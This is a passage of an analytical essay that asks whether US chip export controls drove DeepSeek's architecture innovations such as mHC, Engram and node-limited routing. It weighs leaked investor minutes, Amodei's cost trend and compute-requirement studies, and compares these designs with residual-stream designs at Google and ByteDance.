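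In July 2026, a leaked transcript of Liang's meeting with investors spread online. If it is genuine, Liang came close to stating the theory of induced innovation. Explaining why DeepSeek could have a lasting cost advantage over American companies, he said, "Because they don't have to do it, they don't develop the capability." The translation is from The Low Down, a newsletter from the consultancy Momentum Works, which translated parts of the transcript. Liang was talking to investors, so he had a reason to present thrift as a strength.

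Neither Liang nor DeepSeek had confirmed the minutes when the Chinese business news service Yicai reported on them. But according to Fortune (2026), DeepSeek then delayed signing agreements with new investors, partly because Liang was frustrated by online reports of his remarks. This makes the leak more likely to be at least partly authentic.

According to the minutes, as reported in Zhang's Yicai article *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*, DeepSeek had computing power equivalent to about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, and most of the hardware had arrived in the previous two months. Unless DeepSeek had retired a lot of older equipment, it therefore had the equivalent of fewer than 10,000 when it developed mHC. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* adds that Huawei had allocated 16,000 Ascend 950s to the company and that Liang spoke of being able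 to "acquire some noncompliant chips".

By 2026, money had also become a limit. According to the minutes, DeepSeek couldn't have afforded to train a model with 800 billion active weights even if it had spent all its new funding on computing. Liang gave that figure as the size of the largest current models. He cited both China's lower investment in AI and the restrictions on chip purchases, and either could explain DeepSeek's thrift.

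Liang also told the investors that early exploration needs very few chips, because "what it needs is ideas". He was discussing continual learning, the unsolved problem of getting a model to keep learning after its training. His point probably applies to early architecture research too, but testing a design like mHC at a useful size requires a cluster.

### The normal trend

In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, argued that DeepSeek's savings were nothing unusual. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and supports tighter export controls. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he reasons as follows:

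1. Better methods reduce the cost of training a model of a given quality by a factor of about 4 each year.
2. Early in 2025, one would therefore expect a model as good as the leading American ones of the previous year to cost 3 to 4 times less.
3. V3 was worse than those models, by an amount worth about another factor of 2.
4. If V3 cost about 8 times less to train than they did, it was merely on trend.

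He put the training cost of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at "a few $10M's". If that means $20 million to $50 million, DeepSeek's estimate of $5.6 million for V3 is 4 to 9 times lower, which fits his trend. But the annual factor of 4 is his own guess, and his argument shows only that DeepSeek's savings were of ordinary size. It doesn't explain why DeepSeek made them, since two laboratories can improve at the same rate for different reasons.

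Amodei also claimed that the controls were "not the main factor" behind DeepSeek's innovations, because the company was not much shorter of chips than its American rivals. He relied on reports, which he said might be wrong, that it had 50,000 Hopper chips. The leaked minutes suggest a much smaller number. Part of the difference may come from the much slower H20s in the reported total. But if most of DeepSeek's computing power arrived in 2026, Amodei underestimated how short of chips it had been.

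According to the minutes, DeepSeek also believed it was 12 to 18 months behind the leading American companies and had achieved comparable results with about a twentieth of their computing power. His trend of a factor of 4 per year accounts for a 4- to 8-fold reduction over that period. That would leave a factor of 2.5 to 5 for something else, such as unusual efficiency or learning from the answers of American models. The report of the minutes doesn't include DeepSeek's method of comparison, so this estimate is rough.

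mHC itself is an ordinary improvement by Amodei's standards. He writes that every leading laboratory regularly finds changes that multiply the value of its computing power, and that many of them are worth about 1.2 times. The estimates for mHC, after its extra training time, range from 1.18 to 1.32. At Amodei's rate, the whole field makes that much progress in six to ten weeks.

Rich laboratories have good reason to look for such gains. Amodei argues that they put every saving into training better models instead of spending less. A method that makes computing 1.25 times as effective cuts the cost of reaching a given quality by 20%. That saves $1.1 million on a run like V3's and $200 million on a billion-dollar run. This is the second of Acemoglu's two effects, in which an invention is more valuable where there are more chips to use it on.

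Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) took the opposite position in the same month. It argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress because they led Chinese engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. That can be true only if the efficiency gains outweigh the loss of chips.

If each new method is worth 1.25 times and the gains multiply, one can calculate how many would make up for a shortage:

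| Chips compared with a rival | Methods needed |
|---|---|
| Half as many | 3.1 |
| A tenth as many | 10.3 |
| A hundredth as many | 20.6 |

The last two rows correspond to Lin's estimate of the gap between China and the United States. The calculation also assumes that the rival doesn't use the same methods. DeepSeek publishes its methods, and Amodei expected American laboratories to apply any that were new to them. mHC therefore does little to offset a chip shortage, whatever prompted its development.

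### How much computing research needs

In *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, Barnett (2025) of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute measured how much computing it took to develop 36 methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The methods range from the Transformer, the basic design of nearly all language models, to training with 8-bit numbers. For each method, Barnett used the paper that introduced it to add up the arithmetic for every model the researchers had trained, and estimated the speed of their hardware where the paper gave enough detail. Nine of the methods needed almost no training, because they perform an existing calculation faster without changing the result.

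The study then tests how many of these methods researchers could have developed under strict limits on computing power. A cap at the amount of computation used to train GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, would have ruled out only about half of them, as would a limit of eight H100s. Barnett concludes that export controls are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress in countries such as China, because those countries probably already have enough hardware.

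Barnett's figures for the experiments behind all 36 methods add up to about 1.5 × 10^24 FLOPs. At the speed DeepSeek measured in training, the 2,048 H800s used for V3 could do that much computation in 22 days, less than half the length of V3's main training run. The published mHC runs took about 3 × 10^22 FLOPs, or half a day on that cluster, and 25 of the 36 methods each needed less.

The list also gives a small direct comparison between DeepSeek and laboratories with free access to chips. It contains eight methods from 2024:

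| Method | Developed by | FLOPs, 10^21 |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting several tokens at once | Meta | 385 |
| DeepSeek's version of the same idea | DeepSeek | 174 |
| Latent attention | DeepSeek | 156 |
| Finishing training on high-quality text | US-based academic group | 125 |
| DeepSeekMoE, the expert design behind V3 | DeepSeek | 119 |
| Training a model to fill gaps in text | DeepSeek | 86 |
| Scaling laws for Llama 3 | Meta | 66 |
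| A new way to balance work among experts | DeepSeek | 3 |

The median is 119 for DeepSeek's five methods and 125 for the other three. Eight methods are too few for a firm conclusion, but these medians don't suggest that DeepSeek had to run smaller experiments.

Barnett lists several reasons for caution. Papers rarely report failed experiments. If DeepSeek had needed ten failures of the same size for every success, reproducing the whole list would have taken its cluster eight months instead of three weeks. Later tests at larger scale are often missing, and so are methods that companies such as OpenAI keep secret. The study also covers only a past period when the leading laboratories had plenty of chips. Barnett considers it plausible that strict limits would push researchers toward methods that take less computing to develop, a form of induced innovation.

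The computation used to develop a new method also grew by a factor of about 2.5 each year, excluding methods that needed almost no training. If that continues, the typical method in 2028 will take 10^24 FLOPs. V3's cluster would need about 15 days for each one, so a laboratory of that size would have little time for failed attempts. A shortage of chips could therefore harm research more in the coming years than it did when DeepSeek developed mHC.

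### Gains that depend on scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) implies that a chip shortage could also make new methods less useful. The researchers, most of them at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), began with an earlier estimate that better algorithms had made language model training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, and tried to find out which inventions were responsible.

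They first replaced the modern components of a small Transformer with older ones, one at a time, and measured how much more computing the model needed to reach the same loss. For most components, the increase was less than a factor of 2. The gains also overlapped. A model with all the improvements they had studied was 7.9 times as efficient as an LSTM, an older type of model, although they had predicted 21.7 times by multiplying the separate gains. An estimate for mHC alone may likewise overstate what it adds to a model that already has many other improvements.

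Gundlach and colleagues then trained Transformers and LSTMs of different sizes. They found that the Transformer's advantage grew as the models improved:

| Point of comparison | Transformer's gain over the LSTM |
|---|---|
| Loss of 3.4 above the floor | 7.9 times |
| Loss of 2.5 above the floor | 29 times |
| Computing budgets typical of 2017 | About 77 times |

The researchers could account for a total gain of 3,360 times. In logarithmic terms, 88% of it came from two changes whose value depends on scale: the switch to the Transformer and a better balance between model size and training text. They conclude that algorithmic progress has helped developers with large computing budgets more than those with small ones. But their largest model had only 29 million weights, so the totals depend on a long extrapolation.

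Economists often measure progress by treating a model's capability as the quality of its algorithms multiplied by its training compute, which implies that a better algorithm helps every developer in proportion. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) rejects this assumption and considers an extreme alternative, in which better algorithms help only as long as a developer has enough compute to exploit them. Suppose that the quality of algorithms rises from 50 to 200, on a scale where a developer can exploit quality up to the level of its compute. A developer with a compute of 1,000 gets the full benefit, while one with 100 benefits only from the first doubling, from 50 to 100.

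If this is even partly right, chip limits force a laboratory to train smaller models and also reduce what it gains from each new idea. This would also weaken Amodei's argument, because a laboratory whose computing budget stays the same may not get his annual factor of 4.

mHC doesn't seem to be a method of this kind. In DeepSeek's and Moonshot's tests, its benefit stayed roughly constant as the models grew. It looks more like the modest component changes that Gundlach and colleagues tested, which help large and small developers by about the same factor. So mHC has no special value for a laboratory that is short of chips.

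### Residual connections at other laboratories

If scarce chips had led researchers to redesign the residual connection, laboratories with plenty of chips should have shown less interest in it. Google's researchers were working on it before ByteDance published hyper-connections. In 2023 they introduced AltUp, short for "alternating updates", which widens the list of numbers for each token into several blocks. At each layer, the model does the following:

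1. It predicts new values for all the blocks by mixing the old ones with a small table of learned weights.
2. It runs the layer's full computation on just one block.
3. It compares the result with the prediction for that block, and uses the difference to correct all the blocks.

AltUp already had parallel streams, learned mixing weights, and learned weights for writing a layer's result into each stream. HC added learned weights for reading from the streams, and mHC added the constraint. Google used AltUp with four blocks in Gemma 3n, a small open model for phones and laptops. It released Gemma 3n in mid-2025, about six months before DeepSeek published mHC.

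Other groups changed the residual connection in different ways:

| Design | Year | Developed at | Main change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AltUp | 2023 | Google | Several blocks, with full computation on one per layer |
| DenseFormer | 2024 | Two Swiss universities | Each layer receives a weighted average of all earlier outputs |
| Hyper-connections | 2024 | ByteDance | Parallel streams with learned reading, writing and mixing |
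| LAuReL | 2025 | Google | Learned weights and a small extra calculation on the residual path |
| DeepCrossAttention | 2025 | Google | Layers combine earlier outputs differently for each input |
| Residual Matrix Transformer | 2025 | University of California, Santa Cruz | A table of stored features replaces the residual stream |

In their review of earlier work, Xie and colleagues cite all of these except AltUp. They place mHC in this line of research and present widening the residual stream as a new way to scale up models, alongside adding computing power and training text.

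Google's work is consistent with the theory of induced innovation, because its engineers also faced a shortage, in their case of fast memory on phones. Gemma 3n can keep a large part of its weights outside the processor's fast memory, much as Engram does with its table. Hardware limits may well have encouraged both ideas, but Google's limits had nothing to do with export rules.

ByteDance's position is less clear because it was subject to the same American rules as DeepSeek but was also among Nvidia's largest customers. The research firm Omdia estimated that ByteDance ordered about 230,000 Nvidia chips in 2024, including H20s, roughly as many as Meta. Large Chinese technology companies also found ways around the rules later. ETO's *Chinese AI undercuts American models* (2026) summarizes a Chinese report from June that they were increasingly buying restricted B300s directly instead of through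 intermediaries, though the summary doesn't name the companies.

Hyper-connections didn't take many chips to develop either. The run with ByteDance's most striking result took about 3.9 × 10^21 FLOPs, by the usual rule of thumb. A single machine with eight H800s could have done that in 15 days.

Alibaba and Moonshot have since described residual designs related to mHC. It is harder to tell whether American companies have adopted mHC, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't publish the full designs of their leading models.

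### Four questions about three designs

Node-limited routing, Engram and mHC are the three DeepSeek designs with the most plausible links to scarce hardware. If export controls shaped any of these designs, one would expect its developers to name the limit, the design to save the restricted resource, laboratories without the restriction to be less interested in it, and DeepSeek to reconsider it once it had different chips.

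Routing is the most surprising of the three cases. It is the only one whose developers mention an export restriction, yet it relies on the links that Nvidia had slowed to comply with export controls. Microsoft researchers had also published a related method in 2022, called Gating Dropout, which sometimes keeps tokens on their own machine during training to reduce network traffic.

The answers about later chips are the weakest evidence. DeepSeek dropped the routing limit in V4, but that model also uses fewer experts per token, so the new chips may not be the reason. DeepSeek kept mHC, but it was probably still short of chips, so scarcity could have inspired the design.

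| | Node-limited routing | Engram | mHC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do the developers name the limit? | Yes, they describe the H800's slower links and the regulatory reason for them | In part: they name limited chip memory, but no export rule | No, they discuss memory traffic as a cost of wider residual streams |
| Does the design save the restricted resource? | No, it saves InfiniBand traffic and relies on the slowed NVLink | Yes, it saves fast memory, but only when running a finished model | In part: it saves arithmetic for a given quality, but uses more memory and bandwidth |
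| Did unrestricted laboratories do something similar? | Yes, Microsoft, with a looser method | Yes, Google, with SCONE and Gemma 3n | Yes, Google, with AltUp and later designs |
| Did it change when the chips changed? | Yes, DeepSeek dropped it in V4 | No sign of it: DeepSeek first used it in a main model in September 2026, after it had Blackwells | No, DeepSeek kept it in V4 and V4.1-Flash |
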